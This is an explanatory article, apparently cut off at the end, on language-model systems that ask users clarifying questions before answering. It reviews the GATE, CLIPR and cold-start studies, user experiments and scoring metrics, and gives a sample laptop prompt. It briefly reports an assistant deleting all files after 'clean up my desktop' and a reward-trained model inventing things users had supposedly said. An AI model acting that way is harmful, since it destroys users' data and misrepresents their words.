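# Language models that ask the user questions before producing an output

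## How a system that asks first is built

Most products built on large language models answer a request immediately and guess whatever it left out. Some systems first ask the user a series of questions, and write the answer, plan, program or image description only after the user replies. Asking such questions is an old way to clear up vague wording. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that a single well-chosen question improves search results, but that systems still rarely ask.

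Suppose a person types only "Recommend a laptop", without giving a budget or intended use. A light laptop for writing and a heavy one for games would both fit the request, but the person may be happy with only one of them. Such a request is *underspecified*, meaning that several outputs fit its wording but the user would not like them equally.

When a buyer wants a laptop recommendation, for example, a system that asks first sends the request to the model with an instruction to find out what is missing. The model first asks what the laptop will mostly be for, and the buyer replies that a daughter is about to start an architecture degree. The surrounding program, which is ordinary code that calls the model and displays its output, adds the question and reply to a record and calls the model again. The system then either asks another question or stops. An architecture student will probably need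 drawing software and so a decent graphics chip, but the budget is still unknown. The model therefore asks for the most the buyer would pay, and the buyer types "about 1,200 euros". A third question might be about weight, since the daughter will carry the laptop across a campus. When the questions end, the program makes one last call with the request, the replies and an instruction to recommend, and the buyer sees two or three laptops with reasons for each.

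A *clarifying question* is one the model asks the user to learn something the request left out. *Elicitation* means drawing out a user's wishes or knowledge, here through clarifying questions. The *asking step* produces the questions, and the *output step* produces the result. The *transcript* is the record passed from the asking step to the output step. A *stopping rule* is whatever ends the questions, whether a time limit, a fixed number of questions, the model's decision or the user's. The *question budget* is the largest number of questions the model may ask.

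### What the questions compete with

Asking can help because the user and the model have different information. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses the example of choosing a holiday. The traveller has a sense of their own tastes but doesn't know exactly what is available, while the model has the whole range of holidays but no information about the traveller. Each question narrows that gap, but people don't like answering questions.

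Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat a user's wishes as a function f that gives the right judgment on every case (this laptop yes, that one no). Whatever the user supplies, in whatever form, is a specification s. From s the model builds an imitation of the user's judgment, f̂(s). A good way of obtaining s keeps this sum low, on average over users:

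α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

C is the effort required of the user, for instance the number of words they typed. A is the distance between the imitation's judgments and the user's own, and α and β set how much each term counts. Their system never calculates the sum, and its prompts only steer the model toward a low value.

The same formula covers the alternatives to generated questions. One is the *user-written prompt*, in which users describe what they want without being asked any questions. Li and colleagues gave people in this condition up to five minutes to write a paragraph detailing all their preferences. Someone who knows laptops can do that well, but the architecture student's parent may never think of the graphics chip. Another is the *fixed list*, which asks every user the same questions in the same order, as a form does. Its author can check the questions in advance and the replies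 take little effort, but the list can't follow up when the parent mentions architecture.

The remaining alternative is to *guess*, where the model fills the gaps with what most people would want and C falls to zero. How much a bad guess matters depends on the task. In the laptop example, it wastes a minute of the reader's time. OpenAI (2025) gives a worse case in its published rules for its models' behaviour, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI advises working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and asking where appropriate.

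People also differ in how many questions they will tolerate. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable a model's replies are to a particular user, distinguishes users who dislike questions, those who want one precise question up front, and those who enjoy two or three quick ones. Another group likes a best guess followed by exactly one question.

### What to learn, and what the user has already said

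Three groups have published prompts for the asking step, and the prompts have similar parts even where the wording differs. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 in their method, GATE (generative active task elicitation), to question people and then predict which news articles they would read, when they would consider stealing a loaf of bread acceptable, and what they would accept as a valid email address. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with users the system knows nothing about yet. Its main method calculates which questions to ask, but its baseline uses a prompt that leaves the questions to a small Llama model, with GPT-4.1 writing the final answer. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a system called CLIPR, tested on household-robot tasks with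 several acceptable actions, such as choosing which drink to bring with a sandwich.

Each prompt specifies early on what the model should find out. In the GATE prompt for news, the goal is to learn which topics the user likes to read about. The prompt adds "go for breadth rather than depth", presumably to keep the model from spending the whole five minutes on one topic. It also includes an instruction not to treat any reply as complete.

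The cold-start prompt limits the questions to how the user wants information presented, and adds "Do NOT attempt to solve or answer their task". That instruction guards against premature answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often propose a final solution before they have the facts and then rely on it too heavily.

Hyk and Saisubramanian paste a set of example tasks into the prompt. Each example includes a setting, a request and the candidate actions, but omits the action the user would prefer. The model compares these examples with the conversation so far. It treats a feature of the options as open if the options in at least one example differ on it and the user's replies haven't yet settled how they want it treated. The questions therefore come more from choices the robot will face than from the model's general notions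 of what people care about. This looks like the most useful of the three ideas for a shop or a robot. For example, a laptop seller could paste in part of the stock list, and if every machine on it has a backlit keyboard, the model has no reason to ask about that feature.

The prompt includes the conversation so far so that the model does not ask the same thing twice. GATE builds a new prompt for each question, containing the goal, all earlier questions and replies, and an instruction to ask the question that will reveal the most "beyond what has already been queried for above". The other two systems each keep a running conversation under one standing instruction, which in CLIPR includes "don't repeat yourself".

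Li and colleagues also tried a looser design in which users could converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the main task. Restricting the model to one type of question reduced these problems. The researchers mention this in a footnote, without figures, and their main experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current models. The published design is closer to an interview than to a chat, and participants were asked not to question the chatbot because it could not respond.

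### One short question in plain words

The GATE prompt requires a "bite-sized" question that does not ask for too much at once, makes sense to non-experts and contains no unexplained jargon. Bose and colleagues ask for one clear, concise question per turn. The prompt in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) illustrates the same style with an example. A user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city, the user says Salt Lake City, and the assistant answers. That prompt also discourages asking repeatedly and listing every possible meaning of the request before asking the question.

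Some evidence on how to word questions comes from surveys. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), people compared original survey questions with versions that a language model had pretested, and in four of five pairs more of them found the pretested version clearer. They said it was specific, short and in simple English. A few complained of loaded wording, such as "in-depth", which one participant thought biased the question. The word "premium" is loaded in the same way in "How much do you value premium build quality?"

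Wording a question plainly does not help a user who has no preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out in *Beyond expert users* that a hiker who has never heard of lug depth, a property of boot soles, cannot answer a question about it. They sort features by what a person needs before forming a preference. A question is enough for price or size, but the person needs to see examples for some features and needs an explanation for others.

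In a test of this approach with 25 people and ten features of a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small and covered one product, and any non-empty reply counted as a preference, so it does not show that the new preferences were good ones. Still, it suggests that "no jargon" is too simple a rule. If the screen's colour accuracy matters to an architecture student, the model may have to explain it in a sentence before asking, which the GATE wording allows.

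### The form of the reply

A question also fixes what kind of reply is easy to give.

| Form | A laptop question in that form | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | What will you mostly do on it? | GATE, CLIPR |
| Yes or no | Will you edit video on it? | GATE |
| Options | Light with a small screen, or heavier with a large one? | Cold-start prompt, CLIPR's sample dialogue |
| Scale | From 1 to 5, how much does weight matter? | Cold-start prompt |
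| Example to judge | Would you buy this one: 14 inches, 1.3 kg, 1,150 euros? | GATE |

Open-ended questions can bring out the broadest information, but Li and colleagues warn that they can be too vague or too hard to answer. An invented example gives the user something concrete to respond to, perhaps a case they had not considered. Yes-or-no questions can cover something more general than a single example and are still easy to answer. Users could type as much as they liked in all three GATE variants, so they might answer a yes-or-no question with "yes, but only short ones".

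*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no questions with open ones, using a robot that looks for one particular object among similar ones, such as the right cabinet in a house with several. Twenty people tried both kinds of question, and all of them preferred yes-or-no. The median response took 2.69 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open ones. Of the open replies in Korean, 89.1% were three words or fewer, so reply length is unlikely to explain the extra time.

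Yes-or-no questions narrow the candidates quickly, but a wrong reply can do more harm than it does with open questions. In simulation, Kwon and colleagues reversed one yes-or-no answer in five, and the robot's success rate fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. A method that asked open questions about every candidate fell only from 17.5% to 16.9% when the researchers corrupted the feature in question at the same rate. One wrong "no" rules out a whole group of candidates, while a free-text reply usually contains other details that still help. The cabinet task also has a single right answer that the user knows, whereas someone choosing a laptop seldom has one right answer in mind.

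Options and scales fall between these two. Bose and colleagues want every question to be easy to answer, so they use discrete levels with labeled numbers. For detail, 1 is a brief overview, 3 is moderate and 5 is very detailed. Without the labels, one person's 3 could be another's 5. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), each question offers two options, each with a benefit and a downside, so that the user sees what they would give up. GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each of 18 decisions. Two researchers rated all 54 and the team kept the best one for each decision, but a live system has no one to rate its questions.

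A list of options can also be too long or leave out something users need. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) looked at the preset choices on feedback forms. Most participants found eight choices reasonable, though too many could overwhelm. Evaluators thought that an "Other" option without a text box could feel uninviting, as if the company wanted only predictable responses. These findings probably also apply to the options in clarifying questions.

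### When the questions stop

GATE stops the questions after five minutes, and the user may then send a last reply. The time limit caps how long the user spends answering, and it let Li and colleagues compare different methods at equal time. The cold-start prompt sets the number of questions, five in the experiments, and the model stays in its questioning phase until it has asked them all. This also allows a clean comparison, but a user whose second reply settled everything still gets three more questions.

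Hyk and Saisubramanian let the model decide when to stop asking questions, up to a maximum number of messages. They state this maximum in the prompt and instruct the model to end its reply with a fixed pause marker once it has learned enough. When the marker appears, the questioning stops and the next stage starts. Saracay and colleagues combine a similar end marker with limits of five turns and 20 questions.

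The argument for letting the model decide when to stop asking is that users differ. *Let Me Clarify* notes that what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another, so a system needs some way to judge when another question would be redundant. A buyer who opens with a budget, a screen size and a list of programs may need no questions at all. The weakness is that the marker only records the model's own assessment that it has enough information, and nothing in the asking prompt tests that assessment. CLIPR adds a later check by tracking how often its decisions match the user's preferences and going back to the user when the rate drops unexpectedly.

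### What reaches the output step

The simplest way to carry the user's replies into the output step is to paste the transcript into the prompt, as GATE does. Its second prompt contains a statement that a user has certain preferences, the questions and replies, and a request for the probability, between 0 and 1, that this user would want to read a given article. This preserves the whole exchange, but the model has to interpret the replies again for every article.

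Bose and colleagues have the model write a structured profile first. Each preference gets a name, a short description, a value from 1 to 5 and a note of what the user said to support it. The profile leaves out preferences without evidence and anything on which the user had no strong view. The second prompt forbids the answering model to assume preferences "that were not discussed" and tells it to use neutral defaults instead. These rules seem designed to keep invented wishes out of the result, which is a reasonable concern. The researchers also trained a model by reward and tried it with a talkative *simulated user* (a second language model that is given the full wish and answers in place of a person). The trained model made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with these claims.

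After the last question, CLIPR prompts the model to turn the replies into numbered rules that are complete, actionable and specific. For a user who wants cold drinks even with hot food, the rule is "Always serve drinks cold; never hot". The output prompt lists the rules above each request and its candidate actions, and the model returns the number of one action. The rules are short and readable, and in a study with 30 participants, 96.7% agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. However, a passing remark can become an "always" rule that the user would disagree with in other circumstances, such as cold drinks in winter.

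Hyk and Saisubramanian compared the rules with GATE's raw transcript, using simulated users and four models. The rules led to the preferred action more often in kitchen tasks (83.3% against 64.0%), in tidying a house (47.8% against 33.8%) and in fetching objects (67.1% against 60.3%). With the 30 people, the rules scored 84.0% against 69.5% on tasks like those in the examples, but only 87.3% against 85.3% on unfamiliar ones. The rules probably don't account for all of this advantage, because CLIPR, unlike GATE, may return to the user after mistakes. Also, when simulated users took the same kitchen test as the people, the transcript did better than the rules on the familiar tasks (100% against 94.6%).

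Experiments by Laban and colleagues give a better reason to consolidate the replies. They split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models one piece per turn. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list in one prompt, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns. Restating everything in a last turn of the same conversation recovered only part of the loss. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 that way, but it reached 90.9 with the list alone. This favours producing the output from a new prompt rather than at the end of the chat. GATE does this even though it leaves the transcript raw, because the program pastes the transcript into a new prompt.

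The loss persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the drop now depends heavily on the task and the model. Replacing the model's own earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, of 237 conversations they picked because the score had dropped, 63.7% improved when they neutralised one particular reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that leaving out past replies partly restored performance on mathematics problems, and traces one kind of error to a detail the model had invented early on and kept using. The models in these tests could attempt an answer at every turn. A model that only asks questions adds less text of its own that could mislead it later, so the loss is probably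 smaller in an ask-first system, but none of these experiments measured it.

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a system that gathers all the user's answers before producing any output and combines them into one rewritten prompt. In a very small study, a participant who had needed five corrective turns with an ordinary chatbot answered three rounds of questions before seeing the output and made no corrections afterwards.

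### A prompt pair for the laptop request

The pair below is an untested illustration that draws on the published designs. The program fills in the parts in braces, and an "Answer now" button sets the number of remaining questions to zero.

Asking step, one call per question:

> A customer wants a laptop recommendation. Find out what you need to know to choose well from the stock list. Do not recommend anything yet.
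>
> Request: {request}
> Stock list: {sample of laptops with price, weight, screen, battery and graphics}
> Questions and answers so far: {transcript}
> Questions remaining: {number}
>
> Write the one question whose answer would most change your choice. Skip anything the customer has already settled and any feature that all the laptops share. Use one sentence and everyday words. If a technical feature matters, explain it briefly or ask what the customer will do with the laptop. Offer two to four options where that makes replying easier. Always allow "no preference" and "something else", with room to type.
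>
> If no answer would change your choice, or no questions remain, write READY instead of a question. Below it, list what the customer wants, one wish per line, each with the customer's own words as evidence. Leave out anything the customer had no preference about.

Output step, one call in a new conversation:

> Recommend up to three laptops from the stock list for this customer.
>
> Request: {request}
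> What the customer wants: {the list below READY}
> Stock list: {all laptops}
>
> Never exceed a price limit on the customer's list. Do not add wishes of your own. If something important is missing from the list, choose a moderate option and state your assumption in one line. For each laptop, give a reason that refers to a wish on the list.

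## Generated questions against prompts that users write

The laptop buyer could skip the questions and use the same few minutes to write a fuller request. Li and colleagues compared these two options in their GATE experiment. Some people answered a model's questions for five minutes, and others had up to five minutes to write down what they wanted. The researchers then compared how accurately GPT-4 could predict a person's judgments from each type of response. They posted the results in 2023 and published a revised version in 2025.

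### Four ways to tell a model what is wanted

Li and colleagues sort the available methods by two properties. Methods are interactive if the system's questions can depend on earlier replies, and passive if the user supplies everything at once. They are also either example-based, collecting only labels such as a yes or no to an article, or free-form, letting people write whatever they like.

| | Example-based | Free-form |
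|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning: the user labels a given set of articles | User-written prompt |
| Interactive | Pool-based active learning: the system picks the next article to label from a stock | GATE: the model writes the next question |

Labels are quick to give but don't show the user's reasons. Someone who says yes to an article about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. A paragraph written by the user can explain which, but only if the user thinks to mention it. GATE lets users reply in free-form text and asks follow-up questions based on their replies. Li and colleagues found no existing method that did both.

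In the experiment, the active-learning baseline grouped its articles into 15 clusters and drew from each in turn, so a user's replies did not affect which article came next. This probably didn't hurt its performance much, because in simulations, picking the articles the model was least sure about worked no better than picking at random.

Because time was roughly fixed, the user's effort C in Li and colleagues' formula is about the same for every method, so the method with the smallest mismatch A scores best whatever the weights are. Times still varied somewhat because writers could submit early, while the chatbot kept asking questions until the five minutes were up. Li and colleagues also asked people how mentally demanding the task was, since five minutes of writing may tire someone more than five minutes of answering questions.

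### Three tasks and 388 people

The 388 participants were English speakers in the United States. Most came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and some computer science students joined for one of the tasks. Each person used one method on one task and then judged a fixed set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgments using only the person's transcript or paragraph.

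For the news task, people said which of 16 online articles they would like to read, based on the source, the title and a short description. The moral task had 28 situations in which someone wants to steal a loaf of bread, for instance because they are hungry or because someone stole the bread from them earlier. In the third task, people said which of 54 strings seemed to be well-formed email addresses. The researchers wanted people's intuitions, not the official rules, but they used the international standard to think up odd cases with special characters or unusual lengths.

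Such a test is useful only if people disagree, because otherwise a model could do well without learning about anyone in particular. The answers to the test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, the same as a single question on which people split about 77 to 23. An even split would give 1 bit and full agreement 0.

The same June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. Separate groups received open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or invented examples to judge. The user-written prompt was a baseline on all three tasks. The researchers used the two labelling methods only in the news task, where they could draw on a collection of 160,000 articles.

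### What p(correct) rewards

For each test case, GPT-4 estimates the probability that the user would say yes. *p(correct)* is the probability that this estimate assigns to the user's actual answer. If the estimate is 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no.

Suppose a reader would accept articles on AI and tennis and reject ones on the stock market and basketball. Before asking any questions, the model might give each article a 0.5 probability of being accepted, so the average p(correct) is 0.5. After a few replies, it gives 0.9 and 0.8 to the two articles the reader wants, and 0.3 and 0.4 to the other two. For the rejected articles, p(correct) is 1 minus the prediction, or 0.7 and 0.6, so the average rises to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the mismatch A is the average distance between prediction and answer, then the average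 p(correct) equals 1 minus A, and any gain in it lowers A by the same amount.

Li and colleagues chose probabilities because in pilot runs GPT-4 tended to give the same answer for the entire test set when it had to answer yes or no. However, the score rewards overconfidence. If a reader accepts 70% of articles of some kind, a model that gives each one the accurate probability of 0.7 averages 0.58, while a model that gives each one 1.0 averages 0.7. A transcript can therefore raise the score just by making the model more confident, as long as the model's guesses are right more often than not.

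A second measure, *AUROC*, avoids this by using only the order of the predictions. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an accepted case than to a rejected one, with each picked at random. In the example it equals 1, since both wanted articles rank above both unwanted ones. It would still be 1 if the model had given probabilities near 0.5, such as 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4, although p(correct) would then average only 0.575.

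The main results use the area under the curve of p(correct) gained against time, rather than the value of either measure at the end of the five minutes. Suppose questions and a written paragraph both finish with a gain of 0.10. The gains at the end of each minute are 0.06, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 with questions, and 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 with the paragraph. If straight lines connect these points, starting from zero, the area is 0.40 for the questions and 0.22 for the paragraph, so the questions score nearly twice as high for the same final gain.

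That measure is sensible for someone who may stop answering at any moment, but it seems less fair to writers, because few people would submit a half-finished paragraph. The researchers also carried the last score forward to the five-minute mark and subtracted the time people spent waiting for GPT-4 to produce its next question, even though real users have to wait.

### Better on articles and emails, level on bread

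| Task | People per method | Open-ended questions compared with written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 30 to 31 | Better |
| Stealing bread | 30 to 31 | About equal |
| Email addresses | 19 to 26 | Better |

These results use the area measure, and the two wins are statistically significant. Li and colleagues show the sizes of the gains only in charts. In the 2023 version, they also report that question-based methods beat written prompts in seven of ten comparisons by area and six of ten by final score. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on every task, though too few people took part to be sure about the bread task. The evidence for yes-or-no questions therefore looks about as good as the evidence for open ones, and people found the yes-or-no questions less demanding.

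The email result is weaker than the table suggests. Written prompts did slightly worse there than giving GPT-4 no information about the user. Open-ended questions were not significantly better than no information, and only the invented examples were. So open-ended questions beat written prompts partly because the written prompts made GPT-4 perform worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu a few minutes later. A model that applied the written rule literally would get that case wrong.

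After five minutes, the question-based methods were generally still ahead, but not always significantly. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that questions elicit useful information sooner but the gains then level off, so further questions may not be worth asking. Someone willing to spend all five minutes writing a paragraph would gain less from answering questions instead than the headline result implies.

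AUROC also improved, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and varied more from person to person. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, meaning that GPT-4's probabilities were not comparable across cases. Alternatively, some of the gain in p(correct) may have been extra confidence. In a related result, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI responses with what they then reward, found that weights fitted to each individual improved predictions of how high the ratings would be, but not of which responses would be rated highest. The paper recommends testing personalised predictions against a strong baseline pooled from many people. GATE's starting point was only GPT-4's own guess, and a prediction based on the other participants' answers would probably have been harder to beat.

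It is unclear why the bread task ended in a tie. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model held one-hour interviews with 46 people, and the researchers then tested predictions of 25 decisions on value-laden dilemmas. They concluded that interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. The study is only loosely comparable, since GATE asked directly about stealing bread and for only five minutes, but a similar gap could explain the tie if people described their values without saying how they would judge the next case.

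Participants could also look back at their own transcript while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to go with their intuition if it differed from the transcript, but couldn't check whether they did. If participants tried to stay consistent with what they had just written, any method would look better than it is.

On a 1-to-7 scale, people rated the question-based methods no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and rated labeling and answering yes-or-no questions the least demanding. To check whether talking to a model had changed anyone's mind, the researchers compared how many people said yes to each test case after answering questions and after writing a prompt. They saw no difference. This comparison would show a shift in one direction across the group, but not changes that cancelled each other out.

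Writers thought they had been thorough until concrete test cases reminded them of preferences they had left out. They rated how well their paragraph covered their preferences on a 7-point scale, before and after seeing the cases, and the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread. This may be the most durable finding, because a better model would not stop people from leaving things out.

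### Other models as asker and predictor

Li and colleagues repeated the news task with Mixtral, an open-weights model. It did about as well as GPT-4 at both asking and predicting, but it tended to stay on one topic. One person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the person asked to change the subject to running, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario.

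The researchers also gave the old transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer model, for the prediction step alone. Open-ended questions still beat every baseline on articles, but the email results got worse, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4o's sensitivity to noisy replies. One person answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and later accepted an ordinary address with a period there. GPT-4o predicted a rejection, while GPT-4 had predicted correctly. But the reply may not have been noise. The question was ambiguous, which can mislead even a more capable model, because "no" can mean either that the period is unnecessary or that it is forbidden.

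None of this is evidence about the models of late 2026, which may ask better questions and may also get more out of a carelessly written paragraph. Systems that interview people are still used to predict taste. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes one with two agents: one asks the questions, and the other analyses the replies and tracks what remains to be covered. Such tracking might have prevented Mixtral's detour. However, the comparison in the paper's title is with human predictors, not with descriptions that users write themselves.

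### Documents written with and without questions

GATE scores predictions, which suits a news recommender because it can act on a prediction directly. But most people who make a request want a finished piece of work. Li and colleagues never had GPT-4 write an email checker from the transcripts, for example, so they can't say whether the program would have been better.

*Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, by Tix and Binsted, describes a small pilot in early 2024 that compared finished documents. Users asked GPT-3.5 for a letter, an email or another short document, and it replied with three questions. It then wrote one version from the request alone and one from the request plus the answers. Eight people completed 14 runs and rated both versions from 1 to 5. The version with answers scored higher for closeness to what they had hoped for (4.46 against 4.08) and for usefulness (3.77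 against 3.69), and both versions scored 4.31 for quality. These differences mean little with so few people.

Participants' comments were more informative than their ratings. People saw no point in questions about their name or organisation, because the plain version left a placeholder they could fill in later. It also introduced ideas they had not thought of. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, a dissertation covering both the pilot and its successor, Tix (2024) adds that the version with answers sometimes repeated users' phrases word for word. Several participants said they would have rated the first document lower if they had seen the second beforehand.

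For its main study, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) changed both the prompts and the comparison. The model first listed ambiguous points, points that deserved more thought, and tips the user might not have considered. It then turned the three most important into "insightful questions". Users saw the two documents side by side in random order and could revise either one up to three times. Requests ranged from a notice for the parents of a school robotics club to "Send my cat a divorce letter." For each new request, the website randomly selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro.

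After exclusions there were 71 pairs of documents from 65 people.

| Judgment | With questions | Request alone | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall, first drafts | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful as it stands, first drafts | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Preferred overall, after revision | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful as it stands, after revision | 13 | 12 | 11 |

In the first comparisons, 58% favoured the version with questions and 35% favoured the plain one. Tix reports a p-value of 0.028 for overall preference, which matches a one-sided test, which considers only whether questions help. A two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two-sided p-value for usefulness is about 0.04. The evidence favours asking questions, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

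The two versions differed in their instructions as well as in the answers. For the version with questions, the final prompt asked for a "high-quality document" with "creative original insights". Tix added the request for originality because pilot users had complained of dull output. The plain version received the user's request and a short general instruction that didn't ask for insight. Some people may have preferred the version with questions because of this added request. A fairer test would have given both versions the same instruction.

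The study also did not hold user effort constant, whereas GATE roughly did. The plain version used only what the user typed first, often a single sentence, while the other version also used three answers from the user. The result therefore shows that extra information helps, which is not very surprising, but not whether three answers help more than three extra sentences written by the user.

In the revision stage, users revised at least one document in 36 cases, and afterwards the lead for questions was no longer significant. A round or two of ordinary corrections may supply most of what the questions would have brought out. But as Tix points out, all the users had already seen the questions, so they could include the same points in their corrections to the plain version. Testing how well corrections work alone would require users who had never seen the questions.

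The choice of model seems to have mattered. After revision, users still preferred the version with questions when the model was GPT-4 Turbo, but no longer did with GPT-3.5 or Gemini. For GPT-3.5, the dissertation describes a strong preference for the plain version. These groups are very small, with about a dozen of the 36 revised cases per model.

People rated GPT-3.5's questions highest for making them think about their request in new ways, with an average of 8.0, compared with 7.61 for GPT-4 and 7.05 for Gemini. Tix concludes that GPT-4 made better use of the answers, rather than asking better questions. If so, the benefit depends heavily on the output step, and good questions won't let a cheap model catch up with an expensive one, as Tix had hoped they would.

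Of the 65 participants who filled in the exit survey, 60% disagreed that the questions were annoying and 85% were willing to answer them if the results improved. About three quarters said the questions made them consider something new. A few thought the questions were useful even for someone who planned to write the letter unaided.

### Image prompts in 2026

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison that gave people who wrote their own prompts a much better chance. In the study, 128 people each set out to create an image of their own choosing, such as a logo, a poster or a dream interior. Half wrote and rewrote prompts freely for up to 15 minutes and could generate as many images as they liked. The other half had the same time with a system that asked multiple-choice questions.

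Each option came with a sample image, so someone designing a hiking club's icon could click on a mountain or a boot instead of describing one. The system added each choice to a list of requirements that users could edit, and wrote the image prompt from that list. In one session, a 21-word request for a bedroom grew into a 160-word prompt after six rounds of images.

| Measure | Free prompting | Questions with images |
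|---|---|---|
| Self-rated match with the user's intention (sum of four 7-point scales) | 18.23 | 21.84 |
| Images generated before the user was satisfied | 8.06 | 4.88 |

The first row shows a 19.8% improvement. Both differences are statistically significant, and mental workload did not differ significantly. However, the count of attempts overstates the saving in images because it leaves out the sample images that came with every question. Participants also had to answer 676 questions in total, or between ten and eleven each on average, to save about three attempts, and they rated only 53% of the questions as useful. Wen and colleagues note that the saving would matter more with an image model that takes half a minute or longer per picture.

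Participants rated their own finished images, and no outside judge compared the images with what they had wanted. Such ratings may be too favourable to a system that asks questions. *Is That Clear?* found that clarifying questions made people more satisfied, but they also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more faulty ones. Tix's participants at least compared two documents without being told which was which, although they could often recognise their own answers in one of them.

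Wen and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use satisfaction ratings. A simulated user held a full design brief, and a program compared the resulting images with reference images made from that brief. On 29 professional design tasks, the average similarity was 0.47 for the short original request and 0.51 after a language model rewrote it without asking anything. It was 0.60 when a model was simply prompted to ask questions of its own. The margins of error are wide, but the order makes sense, because rewriting can add detail to a prompt but can't supply a preference the user never mentioned.

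### When writing is enough

People who already know how to write prompts may benefit less from questions. In Tix's study, regular users of generative AI slightly preferred the version with questions before revising the documents, but strongly preferred the one without questions afterward. Occasional users preferred the version with questions both times.

Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the free-prompting group, where people who used image generators at least weekly rated their results at 19.73 on average and everyone else at 17.56. With questions, the averages were almost identical, at 21.80 and 21.86. Questions seem to make up for a lack of practice, but neither study can establish this. Tix did not test the differences between groups for significance, and Wen and colleagues had only 35 frequent users and found no significant interaction between experience and method.

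Experienced users in the image study also gave higher ratings with questions than without, but Tix's regular users ended up favouring the plain document. A difference in control might explain this. Tix's program asked three questions only at the start, then left users to type corrections. In the image study, people could change a requirement at any point and carry on answering.

The benefit of asking questions also depends on the task. In the simulated tests, Wen and colleagues' system improved on the original request by 85% for interior design but by only 7% for landmark buildings, though these percentages are rough because each category had only a handful of tasks. They suspect that the image model has already learned what famous buildings look like, so there is little left to ask. The same reasoning would apply to a laptop buyer who types an exact model number.

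The form of a question should also fit the decision it will inform. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that people's concrete requests revealed more about how much response length mattered to them than their rankings of abstract qualities, which revealed little. A user who knows they want half a page can say so in a few words, which is faster and more informative than answering a question about how much they value conciseness.

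Few systems make users choose between writing a prompt and answering questions. Both Tix's program and the image system begin with a request in the user's own words, then ask only about what is missing from it. GATE's participants didn't start with a request, so the experiment probably overstates how much a product would have to ask its users. The mixed design also lets people volunteer things the model didn't ask about, though they don't do so often. In the image study, only 13% of the 1,199 logged actions were additions or changes to the list of requirements, and people chose "Other" for fewer than 5% of questions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options may have covered most preferences, and that typing an answer is more trouble than clicking one.

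Users who write their own prompts also decide what to reveal. Li and colleagues warn that a small amount of information can be enough to infer other personal characteristics, a risk that may grow when the model chooses the topics. Their participants could skip any question that made them uncomfortable. Some participants in Wen and colleagues' study asked for a way to skip a question or go back to an earlier one.

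## Choosing each question by calculation, compared with a fixed list

GATE and Tix's program both left the choice of questions to a prompted model, and neither checked whether another question would have been more useful. A system can check this by having the model write several candidate questions, estimating how much the answer to each would help, and asking the user only the one expected to help most. These estimates take extra time and computing power compared with using a fixed list.

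### Scoring a question by how it divides the possible outputs

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example request "Write a function to search for an item in a list." At least four programs fit that request. One reports whether the item is in the list, one returns the positions of all matches, and two return the position of the first match. Those two differ only when the item is missing, when one returns an empty value and the other stops with an error. The user may accept only one of the four programs.

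Their method repeats six steps for every question:

1. The model writes a sample of outputs that fit the request so far.
2. It proposes several candidate questions.
3. For each question and each sampled output, the system works out what the user would answer if that output were the right one.
4. It scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the sample.
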